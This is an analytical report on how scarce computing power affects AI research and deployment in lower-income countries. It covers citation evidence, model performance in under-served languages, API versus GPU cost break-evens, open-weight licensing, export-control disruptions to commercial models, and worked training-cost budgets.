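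Their estimate for raw citation counts looks much larger, at 61% more citations for ten times the hardware. The two results are compatible because a few famous papers can raise the average while the typical paper's count barely changes. The number of GPUs also mattered more consistently than how new they were. Having ten times as many went with 1.7 times the odds of an award. None of this shows that GPUs cause success, since well-equipped teams may also have better-known authors.

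Outside AI conferences, the link between very large machines and influential research looks stronger. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) covers more than five million AI-related papers from 27 fields. Only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged a supercomputing facility. In most fields, more than 2% of the papers that used both AI and a supercomputer were among the 1% most cited, and in biochemistry 5% were. After adjusting for authors' affiliations and earlier citations, such papers had an estimated 16% chance of introducing a term that others later reused, against 5% for papers that used neither. Bianchini and colleagues caution that stronger researchers may simply get access to supercomputers first. They also report that countries with more supercomputing capacity produce more breakthroughs of this kind, but this is partly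 because only papers that used a supercomputer are counted.

### Why a weak link to citations is compatible with exclusion

Chen and colleagues' measure, GPU capability, reflects a team's equipment but not how long the team used it. It gives the same value to a team that runs four A100s for one night, using 48 GPU-hours, and a team that runs them for three months, using 8,640. Of the 240 papers Chen and colleagues checked that reported GPUs, only 92 gave any indication of actual GPU use.

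Papers also often report fewer GPUs than the research used. Hao and colleagues could compare the number printed in the paper with the author's survey answer for 140 papers, and 46% of the authors had used more than they printed. Respondents' comments suggested that the extra GPUs may have gone into experiments left out of the final paper. Compute used through a commercial API is even harder to see, since someone who sends 100,000 questions to a model in Virginia uses a lot of compute but reports no GPUs.

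Research that nobody attempted leaves no record. Suppose a group in Kampala with four GPUs wants to pretrain a model in Luganda, works out the cost and decides to study how existing models translate proverbs instead. If a conference accepts that paper, it enters the data as evidence that four GPUs were enough, though they were enough only for the project the group could afford. Studies of published papers can therefore show that modest hardware suits much good research, but not how much other research people gave up.

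Slow hardware also reduces the number of ideas a researcher can try. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) contrasts six-day cycles of trial and revision for African researchers with 30-minute cycles in the G7 countries. If both were running the same job, a G7 researcher could make as many attempts in one working day as an African researcher could in three months. Cycle times depend heavily on the job, so the comparison is best read as an illustration, but a count of GPUs in published papers would miss this kind of exclusion.

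Reviewers may add to the problem. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning papers should be judged by their ideas, and that reviewers who expect large experiments by default disadvantage researchers in the Global South and at teaching-focused institutions. The close match between accepted and rejected ICLR papers is weak evidence against a strong effect, but it comes from one conference and excludes people who never submitted.

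Finally, citations don't show who pretrains models. Only 13% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' data dealt with pretraining, while 49% dealt with inference and 36% with adapting finished models. Meta's Llama models were used most. University researchers led 4,851 of the papers and company researchers 1,425, but many of the university papers depended on models that companies had trained. According to Stanford HAI, the number of industry papers among the 100 most cited in AI fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024, even as industry's share of notable models grew.

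Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with company authors at NeurIPS in 2021 used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, which appears to conflict with Hao and colleagues' finding of little difference. The results probably differ partly because the studies classified papers differently. Hao and colleagues used the senior author's affiliation, so a paper by a doctoral student on a company internship counts as academic if her professor is the senior author. Chen and colleagues grouped together all papers with any company involvement and found higher GPU capability in them. The type of average also matters, because Besiroglu and colleagues' figure is a mean, which the best-equipped teams pull up, and about 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best academic ones.

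### What happens to languages

Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for languages whose speakers have little money to spend. Besiroglu and colleagues include such languages, along with neglected tropical diseases, among the subjects that public compute should support. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), poor access to computing and telecommunications also makes it harder for researchers to collect and process local data, so AI systems underrepresent their languages and cultures.

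A shortage of GPUs plausibly explains part of the problem, but it is hard to say how much. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, so for many languages there is little digital text to train on. A cluster in Lilongwe would help researchers clean and use the Chichewa text that exists, but it would not create more.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research by Solatorio and colleagues which found that models score lower on tests in many of these languages, and that people who speak them pay more for the same useful output. Providers also charge in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can make the same service more expensive overnight.

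### Who can check the models

Outsiders need little more than an API account and a budget to test how a commercial model behaves. To test claims about why it behaves that way, they may need to change the training data and train again. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, modest by current standards, would cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million in rented GPUs at the prices Denain and Wu assume. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) concludes that groups without industrial compute can study smaller models and applications but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems. The paper is about the European Union, but its argument applies at least as strongly to a regulator in Dakar.

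Companies also release less of what outsiders would need. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. They estimated that an all-academic team had an 81% chance of publishing its code, compared with about 49% for an all-company team. The gap is 32 percentage points, though they describe it as "about 32%". The estimate is rough because the sample is small.

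Researchers need independence as well as equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues point to reports that Google dismissed an employee after she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. They recommend that companies give outside researchers controlled access to models, independent auditors check developers' claims, and governments fund compute for this kind of work.

Public compute doesn't automatically reach the institutions that lack it most. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the most research-intensive American universities had 71% of the users and about three-quarters of the computing time on national shared systems from 2014 to 2023. Weaker universities often have fewer staff who can write proposals and run the software, and national programmes in other countries would face the same problem.

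### Whether researchers leave

There is only thin evidence that poor access to GPUs leads to the loss of researchers, though commentators often link the two. Winsta writes that a lack of affordable compute makes many researchers limit their work or move to industry, but doesn't measure this. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That count shows that industry attracts academics in rich countries, but salaries are an obvious alternative explanation to compute.

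Stanford HAI's migration data include India and Brazil but no African country. India had the largest net loss of AI authors and inventors in 2025, with a twelve-month average of 16.9 people. If that is a monthly figure, as it appears to be, India lost about 200 people a year out of the 50,460 in the data. Brazil lost about 43 out of 11,100. Moves to the United States have fallen by 89% since 2017. Researchers may well leave for better equipment, but these figures don't show why they leave, so a ministry that buys GPUs mainly to stop emigration is guessing that it will help.

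### Does scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Many people argue that a shortage of compute has the upside of forcing researchers to find cheaper methods. Allen and Taufer write that academics have often responded creatively to constraints and developed ideas that later worked at larger scale. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that could not freely buy the most advanced American chips. Its R1 model briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

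Another example is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. It has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but, according to Stanford HAI, gets comparable results on several tests because its developers removed duplicate and low-quality text from its training data. "Comparable" overstates its performance on at least one test. On AIME 2025, a set of contest mathematics problems, OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, while the other models in Stanford HAI's chart scored between 91% and 96%.

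Neither developer was poor by the standards of most universities. DeepSeek had thousands of GPUs, and researchers need compute to discover an efficient method as well as to use it.

The evidence from ordinary labs is less dramatic but more relevant. In Chen and colleagues' data, 14.5% of the best-equipped fifth of papers were in the top tenth for citations, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Because the rest are four times as numerous, they account for about seven in ten of the highly cited papers. So researchers can do influential work with modest hardware. But none of these studies followed similar groups before and after they gained or lost compute, which would be necessary to show that scarcity improves the work.

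Scarcity probably does most to help researchers find efficient methods when they have enough compute to run experiments but not enough to waste. When a small lab publishes a method that needs less compute, larger labs can use it too. A group with four H100s could train six models the size of Pythia-1B in three months, enough to compare a few ways of filtering text. A company with 2,000 spare H100s could run the same comparison in under five hours if it spread the work perfectly across them.

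## Choosing between a commercial API, an adapted open model and a new model

The five levels run from calling an API to training a model from scratch. An institution short of GPUs should usually choose the lowest one that meets its needs. Higher levels cost more, and a ministry finds them hard to abandon once it has announced them. Finding the right level takes a test set, some staff time and very little compute.

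1. Write a test set from the institution's own tasks, in the language its users write or speak, and fix in advance the score that would be good enough.
2. Run current commercial models on it, along with the open-weight models the institution could host, using carefully written prompts.
3. If an API reaches the target, and the law and the budget allow it, use the API.
4. If not, find out why. Missing facts call for documents in the prompt, and a ban on sending data abroad calls for a locally hosted model. Fine-tuning is for a model that handles the language or the task badly.
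5. Continue a model's pretraining only if fine-tuning leaves a real gap and the language has enough text to learn from.
6. Train a new model only if no existing one can serve as a base, or if the purpose is to learn how to train models and that purpose has its own budget.
7. Repeat the test every six months and whenever a provider replaces a model, because the gap that justified climbing may have closed.

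### Writing the test set

Public benchmarks rarely contain a clinic's referral letters or a water company's complaints, so the institution has to write its own test questions. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this well in a language with little test material. Its 3,920 Burmese examples cover seven tasks, including translation, summarising and spotting hate speech. Native speakers removed unclear or unnatural text and retranslated English material where the existing Burmese versions were poor. They then voted on whether each translation was complete, fluent and sensible, and revised any item on which the vote was not unanimous.

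Aung and colleagues corrected typing errors in the sentiment examples but kept the distorted spellings in the hate-speech examples, because people misspell hateful words on purpose to get past filters. An institution should likewise keep its users' mistakes, slang and mixed languages.

An organisation's own test set can be small. Orange, the French telecoms group, tested models for customer service in Wolof, a language with 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 63 tasks, 13 of which use the company's own material. Several of those 13 contain only 122 questions or 150 customer conversations, which Wolof-speaking staff annotated.

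About 300 test items is a sensible minimum for one task. A score of 70% on 300 items is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, and on 50 items by about 13. When two models answer the same items, the gap between their totals is probably real if it is more than twice the square root of the number of items that only one of them got right. If model A alone is right on 30 items and model B alone on 15, the gap is 15 and twice the square root of 45 is about 13, so A is probably better. If the counts are 22 and 15, the gap of seven could easily be luck.

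Staff should keep the test set off the public internet, because a model trained on the questions will look better than it is.

### Running it fairly

A capable model can perform badly when given only a one-line prompt. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, staff should try instructions in both the local language and English or French, add a few worked examples, and attach the document that contains the answer. Lecorvé and colleagues ran all their evaluations with several prompt templates.

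Translation is also worth testing. The institution could translate a customer's Wolof question into French, have an ordinary model answer it, and translate the answer back. In a check of 50 sentences, two native speakers rated Google Translate's Wolof at 4.59 out of 5 for preserving meaning, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. If this approach works well enough, the institution won't need to train or fine-tune a model.

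Someone also has to grade the free-form answers. Orange's team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade Wolof answers, including those from Gemini models, which it might favour. Native speakers accepted 95% of its scores on 450 responses, and the team backed up the automatic scores with a blind comparison by 12 Wolof speakers. A small institution can instead have two colleagues rate 300 answers without knowing which model wrote them.

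### How models do in under-served languages

In recent tests, leading commercial models do best in most under-served languages, and unadapted small open models can be close to useless. The results differ on how much local adaptation helps. The table draws on four of these tests. The Sahara leaderboard, run by the UBC NLP research group at the University of British Columbia, covers African languages, and Orange's suite covers Wolof. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Indian history, law and culture. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports scores in seven South-East Asian languages. Each test has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

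| Test | Commercial model | General open model | Locally adapted or built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| African languages, Sahara | Gemini 3 Pro, 55.7 | Command A, 29.9 | none shown |
| Wolof understanding (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.45 | Qwen3-8B, 0.07 | Wolof-Qwen3-8B, 0.33 |
| Facts about India, in English | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 86.9% | Gemma 4 31B, 62.2% | Sarvam 30B, 48.7% |
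| Facts about India, in Hindi | not tested | Gemma 4 31B, 66.9% | Sarvam 30B, 38.6% |
| Burmese, SEA-HELM | not in the comparison | Nemotron 3 Super 120B, 5.0 | SEA-LION v4.8 120B, 31.4 |
| Tamil, SEA-HELM | not in the comparison | Nemotron 3 Super 120B, 21.8 | SEA-LION v4.8 120B, 56.4 |

**African languages.** The Sahara scores date from March 2026, and newer models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.1, below Claude Sonnet 4's 40.8, so an upgrade may not help an institution's users. But translation has improved quickly. In *AfriScience-MT* (2026), GPT-4o's fluency ratings were 1.3 for Amharic and 2.0 for Luganda, while GPT-5.4's were 3.6 and 3.8. An institution that rejected APIs in 2024 because of their poor Luganda has good reason to test them again.

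Performance also varies widely between languages on the same continent, which averages do not show. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English, while Wolof was among the languages with the weakest results. Gemini 2.0 is now old, so the ranking of languages is more useful than the scores.

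**Wolof.** Orange's project is the clearest success for adaptation. Its team used one or two GPUs to fine-tune 0.6- to 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.33 on Wolof understanding, up from near chance, compared with 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-5. Based on the Wolof speakers' choices in the blind comparison, it had a 57% chance of beating a rival, compared with 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for the original Qwen3-8B.

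Adaptation weakened some of the models' other skills. The 14-billion-parameter version's score on calling outside software tools fell from 0.70 to 0.35, mostly because it tried to use tools when it needed none. The smallest model improved in Wolof but got worse in English. The raters were Orange employees, and the commercial models they compared are at least a generation older than those on sale in late 2026.

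Adaptation can also make a model worse. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested models as language tutors and found that the AfriqueLLM models, which other researchers had adapted to African languages, did worse than the general models they came from. This is probably because their extra training text included code and mathematics, and because the tutoring task was for English speakers learning an African language. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) evaluated versions without instruction tuning, mostly with five worked examples per question. Good results on that kind of test are weak evidence of how a model will behave in conversation.

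**India.** Sarvam 30B, an Indian model pretrained on Indian-language text, trailed Google's Gemma 4 31B, a general open model of similar size, in English and in all nine Indian languages that Jain and colleagues tested. The result has weaknesses. A Gemma model judged the answers, and only the English ones were also scored by simple text matching, where Gemma still led Sarvam by 37.3% to 27.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and also topped the English ranking, and GPT-5.4 Mini translated the questions from English. Answers in the wrong language counted as errors, so part of Sarvam's deficit may reflect language switching.

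A different test suggests the opposite. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), Sarvam-M 24B had the highest average of five open models, at 74.4%, and led on cultural knowledge, but it scored only 46.2% on a multilingual knowledge test where DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 80.6%. The comparison favours Sarvam because the other models are older, and most of the scores in the other categories are multiples of 20, which suggests that some tests had only five or ten questions. It is hard to settle the matter from published figures because Indian developers mostly report their own results on test suites that barely overlap, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

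AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, continued the pretraining of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 models and then fine-tuned them. Its 120-billion-parameter model gained an average of 14 points across seven languages, mostly from languages where the original was weak. Indonesian, already at 70.8, rose by just over two points. The 30-billion-parameter model gained less than five points on average, and its Thai score fell from 62.9 to 62.6, although the text of the paper reports gains in all seven languages.

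SEA-HELM, the test behind these scores, is better designed than most. Native speakers help write the questions, the instructions are in the local language, and each model answers every question eight times. But AI Singapore both builds the SEA-LION model and runs the test, and its comparison includes only the Nemotron family. Aung and colleagues tested a wider range of models in Burmese and found that commercial models led, though regional fine-tuning narrowed the gap. With a score of 31 out of 100, even the improved SEA-LION model is a poor choice for unsupervised work in Burmese.

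None of these tests covers Quechua, Guaraní, Nahuatl or any other indigenous American language. A regional government in Cusco would have to start with its own test set, and results for Wolof may not carry over.

### When renting a GPU costs less than an API

An API bill grows with use, while a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The GPU becomes cheaper once a month's tokens would cost more through the API than the GPU costs to rent. A GPU at $2.74 an hour, within the range that Denain and Wu assume, costs about $2,000 for a month of 730 hours. Against an API at $0.50 per million tokens, it breaks even at 4 billion tokens a month, or about 1,500 a second continuously. Both prices are examples, and the break-even point depends heavily on the API's price.

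| API price per million tokens | Break-even tokens a month | Constant speed required |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 million | 76 a second |
| $2.00 | 1 billion | 380 a second |
| $0.50 | 4 billion | 1,500 a second |
| $0.10 | 20 billion | 7,600 a second |

The comparison makes sense only if the model on the GPU passes the same test as the API model. A small model serving many users at once can reach 1,500 tokens a second on an H100, but a model with 70 billion parameters doesn't fit on one without compression. API providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the price used in the comparison should be an average weighted by the institution's own mix of the two.

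Few public services are busy enough to justify a GPU. A helpline that handles 100,000 conversations a month at 3,000 tokens each uses 300 million tokens, which costs $150 at $0.50 per million. It would need about 1.3 million conversations a month. Orange, whose pilots aim at several million customers, could plausibly reach that number, but a district hospital could not.

If the service runs only in office hours, about 176 hours a month, the GPU has to process 4 billion tokens at 6,300 a second to break even. A service that must stay up costs more than the rental of one GPU, because it needs a spare and someone to look after both. With two GPUs and $1,000 a month of an engineer's time, hosting costs $5,000 a month and the break-even point is 10 billion tokens.

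Cost also depends on language, because models split text in some scripts into many more tokens than text in others. AI Singapore found that the Nemotron 3 tokenizer, the component that splits the text, produced about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the tokenizer in its earlier SEA-LION models. At the same price per token, a provider with a similarly inefficient tokenizer would charge about five times as much to process the same Khmer document. The safest method is to run 100 typical documents through each option and compare the cost per document.

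Falling prices make a long commitment to GPUs risky. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If an API's price for the same quality fell that fast, $0.50 would become less than $0.04 within a year, and the break-even point would rise from 4 billion to 52 billion tokens a month. Open models are also getting cheaper to run, because smaller ones keep matching the scores of older, larger ones and run faster on the same chip. An institution that rents GPUs by the hour can switch to a cheaper API or a smaller model, but one that has signed a three-year contract to run today's model can't, so its calculation should use the API price it expects halfway through the contract. The price of good output in Hausa or Khmer may also fall more slowly than the price of a given score on an English-language test.

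### What matters besides quality and price

| | Commercial API | Open model hosted locally | Adapted open model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Leaves the institution | Stays under its control | Stays under its control | Stays under its control |
| Continuity | The provider or its government can end access | A downloaded copy keeps working | As for a hosted model, but each new base needs adapting again | The institution has to maintain everything |
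| Control | Prompts and the choice of provider | Also the exact version | Also the behaviour on its tasks | Also the training text and tokenizer |
| Skills learned | Testing and writing prompts | Also running servers | Also preparing data and training | Also managing a cluster |

These considerations can outweigh quality, as they did for Orange, whose adapted model did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the blind comparison. Lecorvé and colleagues justify adapting a model by citing the cost of commercial APIs and their conflicts with local data rules. They also note that Senegalese law can restrict access to advanced cloud services.

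Providers' own policies also matter to a data-protection officer. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it kept customer data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A hospital that promises to delete patient queries within a week could not have used Fable 5 on those terms.

A regional provider can combine the convenience of an API with local hosting. Cassava Technologies, a company that runs data centers in Africa, announced in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* (October 2026) that it would host Nemotron models locally and sell access to them as an API. Customers would not have to send data to another continent or run their own servers. Cassava's exchange also handles models from third parties, so customers should ask where each one runs. The announcement gives no scores in African languages, and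 Nemotron's low starting scores in Burmese and Tamil are a reason to test before signing.

Skills are easier to claim as a benefit than to measure. Adapting a model teaches people how to collect text, check translations and evaluate results, but only if they do the work themselves. The paper on the Wolof models lists its team's affiliation as Orange Research, France, so the team may have gained much of that experience outside Senegal. A ministry that pays for a local model in order to train local engineers should write their participation into the contract.

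Of the three options, the evidence for training from scratch is the weakest, and a shortage of digital text can rule it out. Lecorvé and colleagues could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text, too few even for continued pretraining of an existing model to work. Pythia-1B, a small model, was trained on about 23,000 times as many tokens.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Users of a commercial API can also lose access if the government of the provider's country orders it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on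 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A bank in Ohio lost access to Fable 5 the same evening as a bank in Lagos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the shutdown to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same software flaws.

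Access came back in stages. A group of American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide through its own services on 1 July. For customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, it promised only to restore the model as quickly as possible.

The practical damage was probably small, because few institutions can have come to depend on a model in three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer that had tested an older one could switch back to it. The more serious risk is that providers respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider controls for checking their users' nationality, which would make this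 possible.

The US government has also influenced model releases before they happen. Under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small, government-vetted group, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models, and Reddy (2026), in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that within weeks the government was using it to shape releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the system voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so a ministry in Jakarta, for example, can't read the rules that might decide when it gets the next model.

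Customers abroad have some bargaining power, though it is little comfort to a single hospital. Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, writes that the largest and fastest-growing groups of users of frontier systems are in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and neighbouring markets, but considers their leverage largely unused. Stratfor argues that American restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals, which gives Washington a reason for restraint.

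The institution can set up a cheap fallback by choosing an open-weight model that passes most of its test set, keeping a downloaded copy, and writing its software so that changing models takes one setting. Every three months, staff rent a GPU for a day, switch the service to the fallback model and rerun the tests. At $2.74 an hour, the four days cost about $263 a year. The older and less powerful API models are also worth testing, since they were the ones that stayed available in June.

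### What open weights protect against, and what they don't

Nobody else can switch off a model that an institution has downloaded and runs on its own machines. This protects the institution's current service, but it does not guarantee the right to use the model commercially or access to better models later.

Licences for models described as "open" differ in what they allow and for whom. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Cohere offers Command A, the highest-scoring downloadable model on the Sahara leaderboard, only for non-commercial use. Orange also plans to release its Wolof models for non-commercial use, so a university in Dakar could study them but a bank would need Orange's permission. Meta withholds some rights to Llama 4 from companies based in the European Union. The institution should check the licences of the base model, any adapted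 version and the training data, then save a dated copy of each with the weights.

Reliance on a few developers is harder to avoid. Orange tried models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and GPT-OSS families before choosing Alibaba's Qwen as the best compromise between performance and stability. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, or Beijing restricted exports as Washington did in June, Orange could keep using its Wolof models. But they would become outdated, and to replace them Orange would have to adapt a model that had done less well in its trials.

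Running a Chinese model on a disconnected server avoids the risk that a Chinese company's online service will send users' data overseas. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts how South Korea's data-protection authority investigated DeepSeek for such transfers. The downloaded model may still carry political assumptions, as may American models. According to the same paper, GPT-4's description of the Dokdo islands as disputed territory, contrary to Seoul's position, spurred South Korean efforts to build sovereign language models. A government that plans to use a model in schools should test it on the country's own sensitive subjects.

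AI Singapore's experience suggests that changing the base model is manageable. Its SEA-LION models were built on Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and now use Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The Gemma 3 version could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. The programme could switch because it had its own instruction data and a test suite that worked on any model. The data and tests are worth protecting because they remain useful after a switch, while the old adapted weights become obsolete.

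Switching suppliers doesn't end dependence, and some products sold as "sovereign" deepen it. Yew and colleagues compare these products to the concessions that Western oil companies held in the Middle East, where states nominally controlled the oil but foreigners controlled the technology. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since the oil was already in the host country and AI companies bring their product with them. A ministry that buys Nvidia chips to run Nvidia's open model with Nvidia's software should ask whether it could replace any one of the three without losing the others.

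### A decision worked through

Suppose Uganda's agriculture ministry wants to answer farmers' questions in Luganda. It writes 300 test questions based on past calls. Its advisers set a minimum score of 80% correct and require a person to check any answer about pesticides. The scores below are invented to show the reasoning.

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| API, one-line prompt | 64% |
| API, with crop guides and five examples in the prompt | 82% |
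| Open 8-billion-parameter model, same long prompt | 49% |
| The same open model after fine-tuning on 5,000 past answers | 76% |

The ministry expects 40,000 questions a month at about 2,500 tokens each, including the crop guides. Those 100 million tokens would cost $50 a month at $0.50 per million, so a dedicated GPU at $2,000 would make no financial sense. The better prompt raised the API's score by 18 points, which was enough to pass the ministry's target without any training. The ministry should sign up for the API and keep a second provider ready.

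If the law requires farmers' calls to stay in Uganda, the ministry can't use the API unless a provider hosts it there. It then has a fine-tuned model that scored four points below its target, and on 300 questions a gap that small could be due to chance. The ministry could write another 300 questions and test again, which costs far less than continued pretraining. If the score is still too low, it could limit the service to the crops on which the model does well and pass questions about other crops to its advisers.

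## What a training run costs, and whether to rent or buy the chips

Before speaking to a supplier, an institution can estimate the compute bill for training a model from scratch, or for continuing a model's pretraining, from the size of the model, the amount of text, and the chip's speed and price. Most of the error in the estimate comes from the share of the chip's peak speed that the run reaches, which an hour's trial can measure.

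### Estimating one run

The first formula gives the total arithmetic:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Two come from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in when a token passes through the model. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Models called mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those. Text used twice in training counts twice.

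The second formula turns arithmetic into chip time:

**GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × throughput efficiency × 3,600)**

Throughput efficiency is that share of peak speed, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Here is the calculation for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text:

1. Multiply 6 by 7 billion by 2 trillion, which gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.
2. Take the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% efficiency, one chip does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour.
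3. Divide the first number by the second, which gives about 59,000 GPU-hours.
4. Divide by the number of GPUs. The run takes 38 days on 64 H100s and some 20 months on four.
5. Multiply the GPU-hours by the rental price. At $2.74 an hour, the run costs about $162,000, electricity included.

An efficiency of 40% is optimistic, since Denain and Wu's range for the H800 stops at 35%. The bill rises quickly as efficiency falls.

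| Throughput efficiency | GPU-hours | Days on 64 H100s | Cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59,000 | 38 | $162,000 |
| 35% | 67,000 | 44 | $185,000 |
| 25% | 94,000 | 61 | $259,000 |
| 15% | 157,000 | 102 | $431,000 |

A developer can replace the guess by renting the actual cluster for an hour, which costs about $175 for 64 GPUs, and counting how many tokens each GPU processes a second. At 40% efficiency, an H100 handles about 9,400 tokens a second for a model of this size. If the trial shows 5,000, the efficiency is 21%, and the run takes 111,000 GPU-hours and costs $304,000.

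The trial should also compare 8 GPUs with 64. If the speed per GPU drops sharply at 64, the links between servers are probably too slow. If it is already low at 8, the cause is more likely the software settings or disks that can't deliver text fast enough, and both are cheaper to fix.

The same arithmetic covers other projects, here at 40% efficiency and $2.74 an hour.

| Project | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
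|---|---|---|---|
| Continue pretraining a 7-billion model on 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 295 | $800 |
| Train a 1-billion model on 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1,300 | $3,500 |
| Train a 7-billion model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 59,000 | $162,000 |
| Train a 70-billion model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $12 million |

Many bad estimates come from using a chip's advertised 4-bit or 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed, or from counting words instead of tokens. The token count matters because a tokenizer as inefficient as Nemotron 3's is with Khmer or Tamil makes training on the same books cost about five times as much.

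### From one run to a project budget

The cost of the final run leaves out experiments and failed runs. Applying Denain and Wu's ratios of research compute to final-run compute, which range from 4.4 at MiniMax to 10.4 at OpenAI, gives a total compute cost of between $715,000 and $1.7 million for the 7-billion-parameter model.

A team that copies a published recipe could spend less, because experiments on small models are cheap. Twenty trials of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 50 billion tokens, add about $11,500. A false start that runs a quarter of the way before someone notices a fault adds about $40,000. These bring the total to about $214,000, which does not cover the second false start that first-time teams should expect.

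Hardware faults cost much less if the training software saves its progress often. Suppose a GPU or a cable fails every two days, 19 times in the run. With a save every three hours, each failure wastes an hour and a half of work on average, plus perhaps half an hour to restart, which adds up to about $6,700 over the run. With only one save a day, the same failures cost about $42,000, a quarter of the price of the run. Teams should also keep one save from each week, because some faults, such as a batch of corrupted text, show up only days later as a jump in the model's error.

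Storage is a minor cost. Two trillion tokens of text take roughly 8 terabytes, and each full save of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 84 gigabytes because it includes the optimizer's state as well as the model's weights. Storing 12 terabytes for nine months costs $2,700 at an example price of $25 per terabyte per month.

Staff costs depend on the country. The table assumes six people for nine months at a full cost of $2,500 a month each. Its lower and higher compute figures come from MiniMax's and OpenAI's ratios.

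| Item | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $162,000 | $162,000 |
| Experiments, failed runs and generated data | $553,000 | $1,522,000 |
| Storage | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Staff | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| Total | $853,000 | $1,822,000 |

At $15,000 a month, closer to what engineers cost in rich countries, the staff would cost $810,000, more than all the compute in the lower column. A GPU-hour costs about the same in Accra as in Boston, but an engineer costs less in Accra. Teams outside rich countries therefore gain more by using staff time to save compute, for instance by removing duplicate text or tuning the software before the main run.

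### What the largest developers pay

Developers seldom publish the cost of a single frontier run, so outsiders estimate it from budgets or cluster sizes. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024, roughly 3,000 times the price of the 7-billion-parameter run. By the same method, MiniMax spent about $32 million and Z.ai about $27 million, each over about a year. Each sum may cover several models. The sums are also old, and OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is ten times its research compute bill for 2024, although the 2026 figure includes the cost of serving customers.

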